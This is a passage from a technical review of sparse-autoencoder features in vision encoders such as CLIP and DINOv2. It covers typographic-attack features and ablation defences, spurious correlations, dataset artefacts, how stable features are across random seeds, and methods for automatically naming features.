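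*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) reports features of CLIP ViT-L/14 for captions, watermarks and car logos, and one for the character "O" or "0". The last seems to depend on shape, since the letter and the digit have little in common except how they look.

### Ablating the features for writing

To find such features systematically, Joseph and colleagues took pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and made a second set by adding a written label to each. They used the dictionary for the last layer, with a threshold of 1. They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected feature's direction. The final group had 495 of the 49,152 features, or about 1%.

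They don't say how many of the 495 passed the threshold and how many they added for similarity. A cosine similarity of 0.2 means an angle of about 78 degrees. That is closer than two random directions in 768 dimensions usually are, but still far apart, so some of the added features may have little to do with writing.

Joseph and colleagues then tested CLIP on three collections of pictures with misleading labels. They compared their method with Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence that adds a learned token before the class name in the text prompt and leaves the image encoder alone. The table shows how often CLIP named the object correctly:

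| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Ablating 495 features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Removing 495 features lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.7 percentage points, but that figure doesn't measure whether CLIP can still read a shop sign when a task depends on it.

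Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that RTA-100 has 1,000 pictures, PAINT has 110 and Disentangling has 171. The gain on PAINT is therefore about four pictures, and the method's lead over Defense-Prefix there is about one. On Disentangling, which shows everyday objects with words on sticky notes, the gain is about 43 pictures.

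A gain that large is good evidence that the ablated features affect how CLIP classifies labelled objects, but Joseph and colleagues report no control with random features for the writing experiment.

### Words or just lettering?

The 495 features could respond to particular words or to the presence of any lettering. CLIP as a whole must distinguish words, since the written word "iPod" can make it label a meerkat as an iPod. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP on colour words printed in ink of a different colour, as in the Stroop test from psychology. It reports that CLIP tends to give the written word even when asked about the ink, and that the strength of this tendency varies by colour.

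For dictionary features, the most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. Each attention step consists of several heads, which gather information from the tokens in parallel. Liu and colleagues trained dictionaries on openly trained versions of CLIP, with a separate encoder for each head, so that every feature belongs to one head. They then placed writing along one side of each picture and calculated how much the patches with writing supported each feature, compared with the other patches:

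$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{support from patches with writing}}{\text{support from patches with writing} + \text{support from other patches}}$$

Both quantities are averages per patch. If a feature receives 0.9 from the average patch with writing and 0.1 from the average patch elsewhere, it scores 0.9. A head's score is the average over its features.

They repeated the test with scrambled letter shapes in place of real words, and the heads came out in nearly the same order. The rank correlation was 0.978 for ViT-B/16 and 0.794 for the much larger ViT-H/14. They also measured how well each version of the score predicts a head's actual effect, meaning how much accuracy on mislabelled pictures recovers when that head alone is suppressed:

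| What fills the border | Correlation with effect, B/16 | Correlation with effect, H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Scrambled letters | 0.622 | 0.385 |
| Texture | 0.37 | 0.175 or less |
| Solid colour | about 0.55 | 0.175 or less |

Scrambled letters work at least as well as words, so the score identifies heads that respond to lettering whether or not it is readable. In the smaller model, a plain coloured border works almost as well, so some of its apparent reading heads may be responding to borders instead.

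However, a head's score is an average over many features, and the features within a head can still distinguish words. In another test, Liu and colleagues added one of 100 words to each of 2,500 pictures and looked at the ten pictures that most strongly activated each feature that responds to text. In layer 11 of ViT-B/16, 69% of these features had the same word on at least five of the ten pictures. In the late layers of ViT-H/14, the share ranged from 49% to 78%. If the words were spread evenly, at about 25 pictures each, ten pictures drawn at random would almost never include five with the same word.

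Most of these features are therefore selective for particular words, or at least for how those words look. One feature responds to both "Tamron", a brand of camera lens, and "Tabor", which have similar spellings but unrelated meanings. The greetings feature in PatchSAE, however, seems to respond to meaning regardless of spelling. Testing features on the same word printed in different typefaces, on synonyms, and on words that differ by one letter would show how many respond to appearance and how many to meaning.

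Dreyer and colleagues provide more indirect evidence that some features are tied to particular words. They estimated how much each feature contributes to the similarity $y$ between a picture and a class name:

$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the feature's activation. For each class, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of $R_j$ over pictures of that class. Then, in pictures from other classes that CLIP matched strongly with that class's name, they flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above the mean. If a feature normally contributes 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.004, a contribution of 0.030 is five standard deviations above the mean, so they would flag the feature.

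Dreyer and colleagues checked the flagged features by hand and were left with 232 cases in ViT-B/16, 21 of which involved writing. Most of the others came from ambiguous names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Each case concerns a single class name, so a feature for lettering in general is unlikely to be the cause unless the class is itself something printed, such as a menu. Longer prompts made CLIP better at separating real members of a class from pictures with misleading writing. They suggest that a short word in the picture has less influence when the prompt contains more text.

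The 495 features that Joseph and colleagues ablated probably differ in how selectively they respond to words. The threshold favours features that respond to many words. If the added labels were 100 class names used equally often, a feature for one name would need an activation above 100 on that name to pass. But a feature that responded equally to every word would not distinguish "goose" from "tiger", so removing it in the last layer would leave the information about which word was added in place. The gain in accuracy suggests that some of the 495 features respond to many words but more strongly to some than to others, or that the similarity step added features for single words. Running the same ablation on pictures with scrambled labels would help separate these contributions.

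Liu and colleagues also tested the heads they found by redirecting the class token's attention in them away from all patches, so that the heads could no longer pass it information about writing. For ViT-B/16, this raised accuracy on a synthetic set of mislabelled pictures by 18.6 points when they chose heads by how dissimilar the pictures activating each feature were. Doing the same to twenty random sets with the same number of heads lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average, though the best set raised it by 11.8. The chosen heads clearly matter more than others, but the intervention removes everything they gather from the patches, including anything unrelated to writing.

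### Hair colour and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues used the same selection rule on two standard tests in which a model can take a shortcut. In CelebA, the task is to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female without relying on blond hair. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, all pasted onto new backgrounds, without relying on the water or land behind them.

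Each test has four groups, such as blond men, blond women, and men and women with other hair. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst, so it is low if the model relies on the shortcut. For each layer, Joseph and colleagues chose a threshold on validation pictures in two ways. The strict rule looks for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. The relaxed rule accepts a loss of up to 4% in the other groups for a larger gain in the worst one. These are the worst-group accuracies on the test pictures, using the best dictionary at each layer:

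| Layer (from 0) | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 77.78% | 77.78% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 0 | 79.44% | 81.67% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 1 | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.43% | 30.84% |
| 2 | 79.44% | 82.78% | 24.61% | 24.61% |
| 3 | 78.89% | 83.33% | 24.14% | 33.96% |
| 4 | 80.00% | 80.56% | 23.21% | 27.73% |
| 5 | 78.89% | 80.56% | 22.74% | 36.60% |
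| 6 | 80.00% | 81.11% | 22.43% | 33.18% |
| 7 | 81.11% | 84.44% | 22.43% | 28.66% |
| 8 | 81.11% | 85.56% | 22.43% | 24.92% |
| 9 | 79.44% | 86.67% | 22.74% | 22.74% |
| 10 | 80.00% | 83.89% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| 11 | 80.56% | 83.33% | 22.43% | 23.83% |

Under the strict rule, the gains are small. The CelebA percentages all fit a worst group of 180 photographs, which would mean the best result corrects six. The Waterbirds percentages fit a group of 642 pictures, which would make the best gain 14 pictures. Even with that gain, CLIP gets more than three quarters of the group wrong in a task with only two possible answers. Choosing the best of several dictionaries by their test results also makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new pictures.

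In Joseph and colleagues' controls, ablating random features under the strict rule left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 77.78% in every layer, and ablating selected neurons changed it by at most about one point. These results support the claim that the selected features matter, but most random features are probably inactive on any given face, so ablating them would do little anyway.

The ablated features may represent more than hair colour. In CelebA, blond hair is much more common among women, so comparing blond people with everyone else can also select features for make-up, long hair or femininity in general. Ablating those would make CLIP more likely to answer "male", which would improve its accuracy on blond men even if no hair-colour feature were involved. Results for the other groups limit how large this shift can be. In the best relaxed result, at layer 9, the percentages imply that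 CLIP classified 16 more photographs correctly in the worst group and about two fewer in the other groups combined. But CLIP was already about 98% correct on the other groups, so a modest shift towards "male" could correct its uncertain answers on blond men without changing many of its answers on women.

Waterbirds has the same problem, because water birds appear mostly on water in the training pictures used for selection. A feature for ducks could be mistaken for a feature for water. The reference images that Joseph and colleagues show match the intended attributes, but they cover only a few of the features. Selecting features using equal numbers of each bird on each background would remove this confusion. For hair colour, comparing portraits that differ only in that attribute would do the same.

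Joseph and colleagues noticed that the best layers were earlier for Waterbirds than for CelebA. They suggest that a diffuse attribute, such as a background, may be easiest to separate in early layers, before the network mixes it with other information, while a local one, such as blond hair, separates better later. The strict results give this little support, since the best layers for Waterbirds differ by only a few pictures. The relaxed results fit it better, peaking at layer 5 for backgrounds and layer 9 for hair. Still, this compares only two attributes, in two different tasks. CelebA labels many other attributes, so the same method could compare local ones, such as glasses, with diffuse ones, such as pale skin.

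### Changing the attribute in the picture

Dreyer and colleagues tested another attribute, redness, by editing photographs. They trained a classifier to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from the output of a version of CLIP adapted to photographs of skin. Two of the features that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" seemed to represent red or pink backgrounds. When they increased the red in the test photographs, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other photographs rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This confirmed that redness made the classifier more likely to answer "not melanoma".

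They then used one of these features to split the photographs without melanoma into two sets, one with high activation and one with low. The difference between the average embeddings of the two sets gave them a direction for redness. They trained a new classifier on embeddings shifted randomly along this direction, and extra red lowered its accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21.

In the new classifier, the same feature counted as evidence for melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues point out that this would be medically valid if the feature referred to redness in the lesion itself. The feature may therefore respond to red skin inside and outside the lesion, so the name "red background" may be too narrow.

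## Features that come from the training images or the training run

An odd feature may reflect something odd in the encoder, but it may also come from the training images or the training run. A dictionary learns only from the images its makers choose, so a feature may reflect what those images happen to have in common. Training also starts from random numbers and leaves some features half-formed, so a feature may reveal little about either the encoder or the images.

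### By-products of ImageNet

Fry's feature for Italy has several ambulances among its reference images. ImageNet has a class of about 1,300 ambulance photographs but no class for Italian villages or football clubs, so a search of it for the most Italian pictures will probably find ambulances with Italian writing on them. The reference images therefore aren't evidence that CLIP connects Italy with ambulances. ImageNet also has classes for viaducts, suspension bridges and steel arch bridges, which supports Fry's explanation for the bridges in the Harry Potter feature.

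The photograph of a dog with a watermark ending in .it differs because it reflects both the dataset and the encoder. The watermark is there because ImageNet's pictures come from the web, but the photograph ranked so high because CLIP can read, which an encoder must do to connect the watermark with Italy.

ImageNet may have affected only the choice of reference images for the Italy feature, or it may have affected the feature's direction as well. Running the same dictionary on other photographs would help distinguish these cases. If other Italian things replace ambulances in the top-ranked images, the direction is probably fine and only the reference images were misleading.

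Directions can go wrong when two things always appear together in the training images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. Suppose that the encoder has perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1, and that both always have the same strength $a$. A dictionary can use two features, or one feature that points halfway between them:

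$$a\,d_1 + a\,d_2 = \sqrt{2}\,a \cdot \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the activations sum to $2a$ with two features and $1.41a$ with one. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the merged feature, even though the encoder could represent the two things separately on other images.

The dog features that mix breeds are harder to explain, because the dictionary was trained on plenty of examples of each breed from ImageNet's 118 dog classes. Fry took the mixing as a sign that the dictionary has difficulty separating the breeds. A feature for dogs in general helps to reconstruct about 150,000 pictures, while one for a single breed helps with about 1,300, so training may be more likely to produce the general one. But the mixing could also come from CLIP's encoder, since many captions in its training data probably just use the word "dog".

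*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reports on dictionaries trained on only ten dog breeds. In its example, the six photographs whose active features overlapped most with those of a chosen photograph all showed the same breed. This makes it more likely that the choice of training images matters, but it is weak evidence about individual features, because a combination of features can identify a breed even if each feature responds to several breeds. Training a linear classifier on the same CLIP tokens that Fry used would help to distinguish between the explanations. If the classifier can separate the breeds, the information is in the encoder and the dictionary has failed to isolate it.

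### Why a reconstruction can improve the model

Fry found that replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction lowered CLIP's loss on ImageNet for matching pictures to captions of the form "A photo of a hen", even though an imperfect reconstruction should make the model worse. The loss was already lower after 40,000 training tokens.

A reader suggested, and Fry agreed, that the lower loss comes from training the dictionary on ImageNet. CLIP learned from a much larger and more varied collection, so its activations contain information that is useful on that collection but irrelevant to ImageNet's classes. A dictionary trained on ImageNet tends to leave this information out, which makes the classes easier to tell apart. If this is right, the lower loss doesn't mean that the dictionary describes CLIP especially well.

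In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues report similar results for dictionaries of CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINO, also trained on ImageNet:

| Dictionary | Layer (from 0) | Original loss | Loss with reconstruction | Loss with activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP class token, TopK | 7 | 6.7622 | 6.7621 | 6.9082 |
| CLIP class token, TopK | 9 | 6.7622 | 6.7616 | 6.9083 |
| CLIP class token, TopK | 11 | 6.7622 | 6.7578 | 6.9086 |
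| CLIP class token, L1 penalty | 11 | 6.7622 | 6.7853 | 6.9086 |
| DINO, all tokens | 7 | 1.8854 | 1.8694 | 7.1694 |
| DINO, all tokens | 8 | 1.8855 | 1.9786 | 7.1315 |

The gains for CLIP are tiny. CLIP classifies ImageNet well, yet its original loss of 6.762 is close to the loss from guessing among 1,000 classes, which is ln 1,000, or 6.908. The calculation probably used CLIP's raw similarities, without the large factor by which CLIP normally multiplies them. If so, the last TopK result means that the correct label's lead over the average label grew from about 0.146 to 0.150, which might not affect accuracy at all.

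DINO's results are hard to reconcile with the explanation that Fry accepted. Its loss fell at five of the 12 layers, but DINO was trained on ImageNet itself, so there was no larger collection whose information the dictionary could leave out. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction may remove noise, but they don't settle on a mechanism. DINO was trained without labels, so its tokens may contain many differences between pictures that don't help with classification, and dropping some of these could help a classifier.

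Evaluating the same dictionaries on captioned web pictures would test the role of ImageNet in CLIP's case. If the explanation is right, the reconstruction should raise the loss on these pictures, because the information it leaves out would be useful for them.

### Thousands of features that fire together

The rarely active features that make up almost all of Fry's dictionary form a distinct cluster. Fry expected a smaller dictionary to have fewer of them, but retraining with a quarter of the features gave very similar results. In this smaller dictionary, an average image activated about 26 features, but one image activated 6,458, or 39% of the dictionary's 16,384 features.

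This can happen because the encoder vectors of the features in the cluster are nearly identical. A feature is active only if $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero, where $w$ is its encoder vector and $b$ its bias. For example, if 6,000 features share almost the same $w$ and have biases between −10 and −9, they are all off on most images, where $w \cdot x$ is around 3. On a rare image where $w \cdot x$ reaches 11, they all switch on at once, with activations between 1 and 2. A feature count includes all 6,000 even though they detect the same thing.

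Language-model dictionaries have the same problem. Anthropic found that most features in very wide dictionaries were in a cluster of this kind. These features took up most of the capacity and had no obvious meaning. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a dictionary in which more than half of the features were in the cluster, and 95% of those were active on a single input. Their encoder vectors were almost the same, but their decoder vectors, the directions they add to the reconstruction, differed.

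Fry attributed the size of the cluster partly to ImageNet, which may be too uniform to need tens of thousands of features. Given the results for language models, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These features may also be on their way to becoming permanently inactive. Training adjusts a feature only when it is active, so a feature changes more slowly as it becomes rarer and can remain nearly dead for a very long time. Fry's training also included a technique for reviving dead features, which may have kept some of them in this state.

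The training procedure apparently produces a cluster around a shared direction whatever directions are available, while the model's activations influence where the cluster forms. The replication found the same direction with different random seeds, which suggested that it came from the language model. When the replication's author forced a new dictionary to avoid that direction, another cluster formed around a different one.

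When researchers removed the directions of very frequently active features from a language model's activations and retrained the dictionary, few new features of this kind appeared. This suggests that the frequent features came from the model. Nobody has reported running the same test on the three position features that are always active in the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues.

### Which features return with a new seed

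If a feature belongs to the encoder, a second dictionary trained from a different random seed should normally contain it too. To compare two dictionaries of $c$ features, researchers pair every feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} d_j \cdot d'_{\pi(j)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the pairing, and all directions have length 1. If four pairs have similarities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, the stability is 0.52.

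*Archetypal SAE* reports a stability of about 0.5 for ordinary TopK dictionaries of DINOv2, and a similar trend when only 5% or 10% of the training data changes. As a first approximation, it takes this to mean that half of the concepts reappear in another run and half are new. The average alone can't establish that, because it could also be 0.5 if every feature had a mediocre match. In one example, the best match in the other run for the second most important "rabbit" feature had a similarity of 0.58.

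One proposed way to make dictionaries from different runs more alike is to require every direction to be built from real tokens, as Fel and colleagues did for the dictionary with the "Elsewhere" and register features. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung found that the improvement came from starting all the runs with the same directions, which made their dictionaries agree perfectly before training. When the runs started with different directions, the constraint no longer made the dictionaries more alike. We therefore can't assume that another run would find the same "Elsewhere" features just because the dictionary used this constraint.

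Papadimitriou and colleagues studied which features return when training is repeated. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on the outputs of four models that handle both images and text (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). The inputs came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. For SigLIP2, they repeated the training with five seeds. Stability was only 0.16 for all features, but 0.92 for the 512 with the highest average activation in each run, which account for about 99% of all activation. The remaining 3,584 can therefore have an average similarity of at most about 0.05, which is close to no match.

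Features such as "red" and "two women" reappear from one training run to another, but "yaks" and "valentines day hearts" don't, even though they are coherent. A yak feature helps a dictionary very little if few pictures contain yaks, so one run may learn it while another doesn't.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the data, using seven mixtures that ranged from five images per text to five texts per image. The mixture changed how many image and text features the dictionary had, but the most active features stayed much the same. They conclude that these features don't simply reflect the training data. This conclusion is too strong, because every mixture came from the same collection, and a feature that exists because of the kinds of scene common in COCO would appear in all seven. The comparison also relies on plotted maps, without stability scores like those for the seeds.

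### Features for images only and for text only

CLIP and the other three models place pictures and captions in one space, so we might expect a single "surfboard" feature to respond to both. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this with a modality score:

$$\text{modality score}_j = \frac{\text{average activation on images}}{\text{average activation on images} + \text{average activation on text}}$$

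A feature that averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on text scores 0.9. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and nearly all the activation came from these features.

Part of the separation between image and text features comes from the encoders, which place pictures and captions in different regions of the shared space. The dictionary can exaggerate this separation. Suppose a feature needs a value of 0.30 before the sparsity step to stay active, and its value is usually about 0.28 for pictures of surfboards and 0.32 for captions about them. The feature will then respond almost only to text, even though its direction barely distinguishes pictures from captions.

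Some features respond mostly to images or mostly to text, which could come from the encoder or from the dictionary's sparsity step. One test used each feature's direction as a classifier for telling images from text. Many directions did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so the sparsity step probably explains much of those features' one-sidedness. The directions of the most active features often separated images and text almost perfectly, so their one-sidedness more likely comes from the encoder.

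They also looked for pairs of features that link images with captions. A pair scores highly if the two features have similar directions and one is active on images while the other is active on the matching captions. An image feature for surfboards was linked to a group of text features for related descriptions. The models therefore connect images with words, but a dictionary tends to represent the connection with several features instead of one.

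### Do matching features do the same thing?

Two features can point the same way and still be active on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. Li ablated a feature, recorded the change $\delta$ in every output token, then ablated its match from another seed and recorded the change $\delta'$. The pair passes if

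$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of new images. A match that has the right effect at exactly half the strength just passes.

Li trained five dictionaries in each setting and tested 128 features from each against their matches in the other four, which makes 2,560 pairs:

| Encoder and layer | Features | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Sampled features that pass with all four other seeds |
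|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 11.9% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41.3% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 69.9% | 368 of 640 |

Li's controls rule out chance as the explanation for these passes. No feature passed when its partner came from a dictionary whose directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches. Li also trained dictionaries on artificial tokens with the same variances and correlations as the real ones, and only one of 5,120 pairs involving those dictionaries passed. The features that repeat must therefore depend on something in the encoder's activations beyond variances and correlations.

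A close direction wasn't enough. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had closely matching encoder and decoder vectors, and 208 of them failed. The difference between what two features add to the tokens, relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, $\rho$ measures how well their activations agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $c = 0.98$, $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0.7$, the result is 0.63, far above 0.25. This simpler measure, which ignores the later layers, gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

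Some failures might occur because one dictionary splits a concept that another keeps whole. To test this, Li replaced the single match with up to eight features chosen to imitate the original, but almost no additional pairs passed. A weighted combination of all the features helped only slightly more, so splitting explains few of the failures.

The share of pairs that passed depended heavily on dictionary size. In an earlier trial at layer 11 of DINOv2, 69.9% of pairs passed with 3,072 features and 40.5% with 6,144. Applied to whole dictionaries, these shares give about 2,150 and 2,500 repeatable features, so doubling the size added only about 350. These dictionaries were trained on just 4,000 photographs, and larger collections might support more repeatable features.

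Li also wanted to know whether features that pass the test keep their meaning, but COCO's object labels fitted too few of them to tell. More than nine in ten of the sampled features received no name. The test shows that two features affect the encoder in the same way, which is useful for editing it, but it doesn't show what they represent.

### What narrow collections produce

Some researchers train dictionaries on a single subject, which makes the influence of the images easier to see. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on 10,000 photographs of aircraft from 70 families. The encoder was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that Sharma had adapted to recognise these families.

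Several features represent details that would be surprising in a dictionary trained on ImageNet, such as the housings that cover the flap mechanism under a wing, or the struts between a biplane's wings. One feature responds to the windows of business jets and another to those of airliners. The 50 patches that most strongly activate a landing-gear feature all come from Boeing 737s, and two other features are similarly limited to the Boeing 747 and the Dash 8.

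This perfect selectivity is less impressive than it looks because a feature's 50 strongest patches could come from only a few photographs. The test set has about 1,000 photographs, or 14 per family on average, and each provides 49 patches. We also can't tell how much of the detail comes from the images used to train the dictionary, because the encoder had also learned to distinguish aircraft. Training a dictionary on the same photographs with an unadapted encoder would separate the effect of the images from the effect of adapting the encoder.

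Sharma then tested eight chosen features. Blurring the area around a feature's strongest patch changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area. Switching off the feature itself never changed the prediction. The features mark places that matter for recognising an aircraft, but none of the eight is essential to the classifier.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) adapted a small DINOv2 to locate the corners of a runway and studied it in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. Their images came from a flight simulator and three sources of satellite and aerial imagery. They extracted 512 features, with eight active per token, using K-SVD, an older method that alternates between choosing a few directions for each token and improving the directions.

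They wanted to separate content, such as the runway's shape, from style, such as the colours of a particular simulator. For each feature, they measured the percentage of patches on which it was active in each of the four sources, then divided the standard deviation of these rates by their mean. A feature with rates of 1.0%, 1.1%, 0.9% and 1.0% scores 0.07. One that is active on 4% of patches in one source and never in the others scores 1.73. They labelled the lower-scoring half of the features content and the other half style.

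The equal split therefore comes from the method and is not a discovery about the encoder. The paper's examples fit the names fairly well, with runway markings and tarmac edges among the content features and rendering artefacts among the style features. But the score measures only whether a feature is equally common in all four sources, so horizon lines count as content even though they are not part of a runway.

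About 82% of the weight in the model's predictions fell on content features, which Valentin and colleagues take as evidence that the model relies on the right things. However, a version trained from scratch had nearly the same share, 80%, although its typical error was much larger (3.2 pixels instead of 1.9). A feature's weight also depends on its average activation, and rare features are more likely to occur in only one source, so some of the 82% could mean only that content features are active more often.

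A dictionary also depends on which tokens it is trained on. Valentin and colleagues trained theirs mainly on the four patches in each image that mattered most for the prediction, because background patches would otherwise have dominated. They also excluded the top-left patch, which contains a coloured block indicating which of several parallel runways the model should find. The block may still influence the dictionary, since attention can carry information about its colour to other patches.

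### How to tell the sources apart

The most informative tests change one thing and train the dictionary again:

| What changes | A feature from the encoder | A feature from the images | A feature from the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed, including the starting directions | Usually returns if it is often active | Usually returns if it is often active | Often disappears |
| Training images | Returns if the new images contain what it responds to | Disappears or changes | May do either |
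| Size or type of dictionary | Usually returns | Usually returns | Often disappears |

A yak feature can reflect something real in the encoder and still not reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed. The cluster of rarely active features can reappear even though no one can say what it represents.

Some signs of a feature's origin are visible without retraining the dictionary. Thousands of features with nearly the same encoder vector, or an image that activates hundreds of times more features than average, point to the training run. Unexpected reference images that match a large class in the collection, like the Italian ambulances, point to the training images. So does a feature active in only one of several sources showing the same kind of scene. The image encoder is the more likely source when a feature responds as its name predicts on a collection not used to train the dictionary,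 as the Christmas feature in PatchSAE did.

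## Do the labels hold up? Automatic naming, scoring and user studies

A person can name a few hundred features by looking at their reference images, but not 50,000. Several teams have therefore automated the naming, and some have tried to measure how good the names are.

### Names from CLIP's text encoder

CLIP's two encoders share an output space, so researchers can compare a feature's direction with words directly. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a dictionary on the output vectors of CLIP's image encoder. They then encoded the 20,000 most common English words with CLIP's text encoder and gave each feature the closest word:

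$$\text{name}_j = \arg\max_{v} \, \cos\big(d_j,\, T(v)\big)$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's direction and $T(v)$ is the encoding of the word $v$. If a direction has a similarity of 0.31 with "turquoise", 0.27 with "blue" and 0.05 with "lamp", the feature's name is "turquoise". The main results are for a convolutional version of CLIP, and those for vision transformers are in the appendices. The names include "striped", "fog" and "asleep", and the pictures that most strongly activate "asleep" show several species.

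Automatic naming gives each feature the closest word in a vocabulary, so even a feature that responds to nothing in particular gets a name. Rao and colleagues therefore ran a user study on features with high, intermediate and low similarity to their words. Participants judged whether each feature's top pictures shared a recognisable concept and whether the name fitted it. They found the pictures less consistent when the similarity was lower, so low similarity is a useful warning. But it can also mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word, since some concepts, such as "World War I", have no common single-word name.

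Fry tried something similar with the class-token dictionary of CLIP ViT-Large and reported that it "did not work at all". One likely reason is that Fry's directions came from the residual stream, whose vectors CLIP must still process and project before they can be compared with text, whereas Rao and colleagues worked in the output space. Another likely reason is that Fry looked for matches among ImageNet's class names, which have no entry for France or the 1950s. The attempt took less than a day, so it is weak evidence that the method can't work on earlier layers.

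### A CLIP trained to be sparse

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained a CLIP whose own outputs are sparse, so it needs no separate dictionary. They widened the output of a ViT-L/14 from 768 to 55,296 numbers and put a ReLU after it. They trained one model with 0.66% of these numbers active on average and a sparser one with 0.47%, or about 260. The sparser model classified ImageNet with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP trained the same way.

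Each output number acts as a feature that both pictures and text can activate. To name the features, Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and noted which ones activated each feature most. They compared these words with the pictures that activated the feature most, from a sample of 80,000. The pictures for a "British" feature show currency, buildings and food, while its words are mostly names of cities. The "dog" feature responds to photographs of dogs, abstract dog logos and the written word "dog".

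Even a good match needs some interpretation, since a reader would not guess banknotes from a list of British cities. Names can also go out of date as training continues. One feature's name changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham".

Qin and colleagues report that the words and pictures agree for most features, but they don't say for how many. The agreement is still striking because Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most features in dictionaries of ordinary CLIP respond almost only to pictures or only to text. Training with sparsity seems to produce features that are easier to name, but we can't use those names to learn what the original CLIP represents, because they describe the new model's features.

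### Letting a language model describe a feature

Another method uses models that combine an image encoder with a language model. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained dictionaries on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. To name a feature, they gave the encoder a plain white picture and added the feature's direction to every patch token at one layer:

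$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_j$$

The language model then described its visual input. This method needs no reference images. For comparison, the same model also described five reference images, with and without the injection.

They tested the descriptions in several ways. A segmentation model outlined whatever matched the description in new photographs, and they measured how far the outline overlapped with the patches where the feature was active. An image generator also drew pictures from the description. They recorded how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did, where 50% would be chance. The results below are for 1,000 features of Gemma 3's encoder:

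| Source of the description | Overlap with active patches | Generated picture beats random photograph | Average activation on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection into a white picture | 0.204 | 69.1% | 0.353 |
| Five reference images | 0.206 | 74.0% | 0.365 |
| Both together | 0.209 | 80.6% | 0.518 |
| Injection of a random direction | 0.149 | 43.9% | 0.008 |

The random directions are an important control because the largest version of Gemma 3 described the white picture as a stylised bird in flight even when nothing had been injected. Smaller versions correctly called it blank. Since random directions do so badly on the generated pictures, most of the success there must come from the features. The overlap score is much less informative, because a description based on a random direction already gets 0.149, nearly three quarters of the score for one based on a real feature.

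Injection can help with features for backgrounds. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the language model reference images of one feature, it answered "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With injection, it described intertwining branches with small berries. Among the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in overlap, the language model described 125 background features as animals when heatmaps marked the active patches, but only 23 when masks hid everything except those patches. Hiding the animal therefore prevents most of these errors without injection.

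Their search of the descriptions also found features for depth and perspective in Gemma 3's encoder, which is a version of SigLIP. Earlier work had found such features only in DINOv2. But the depth feature is described as a blurred, out-of-focus background. A feature for blur would get the same description, so the description alone doesn't show that SigLIP represents distance.

### Predicting activations from a name

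A good name should let someone predict where a feature will be active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turned this idea into an automatic score for vision, adapted from earlier work on language models:

1. Train a dictionary on patch tokens.
2. Divide each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
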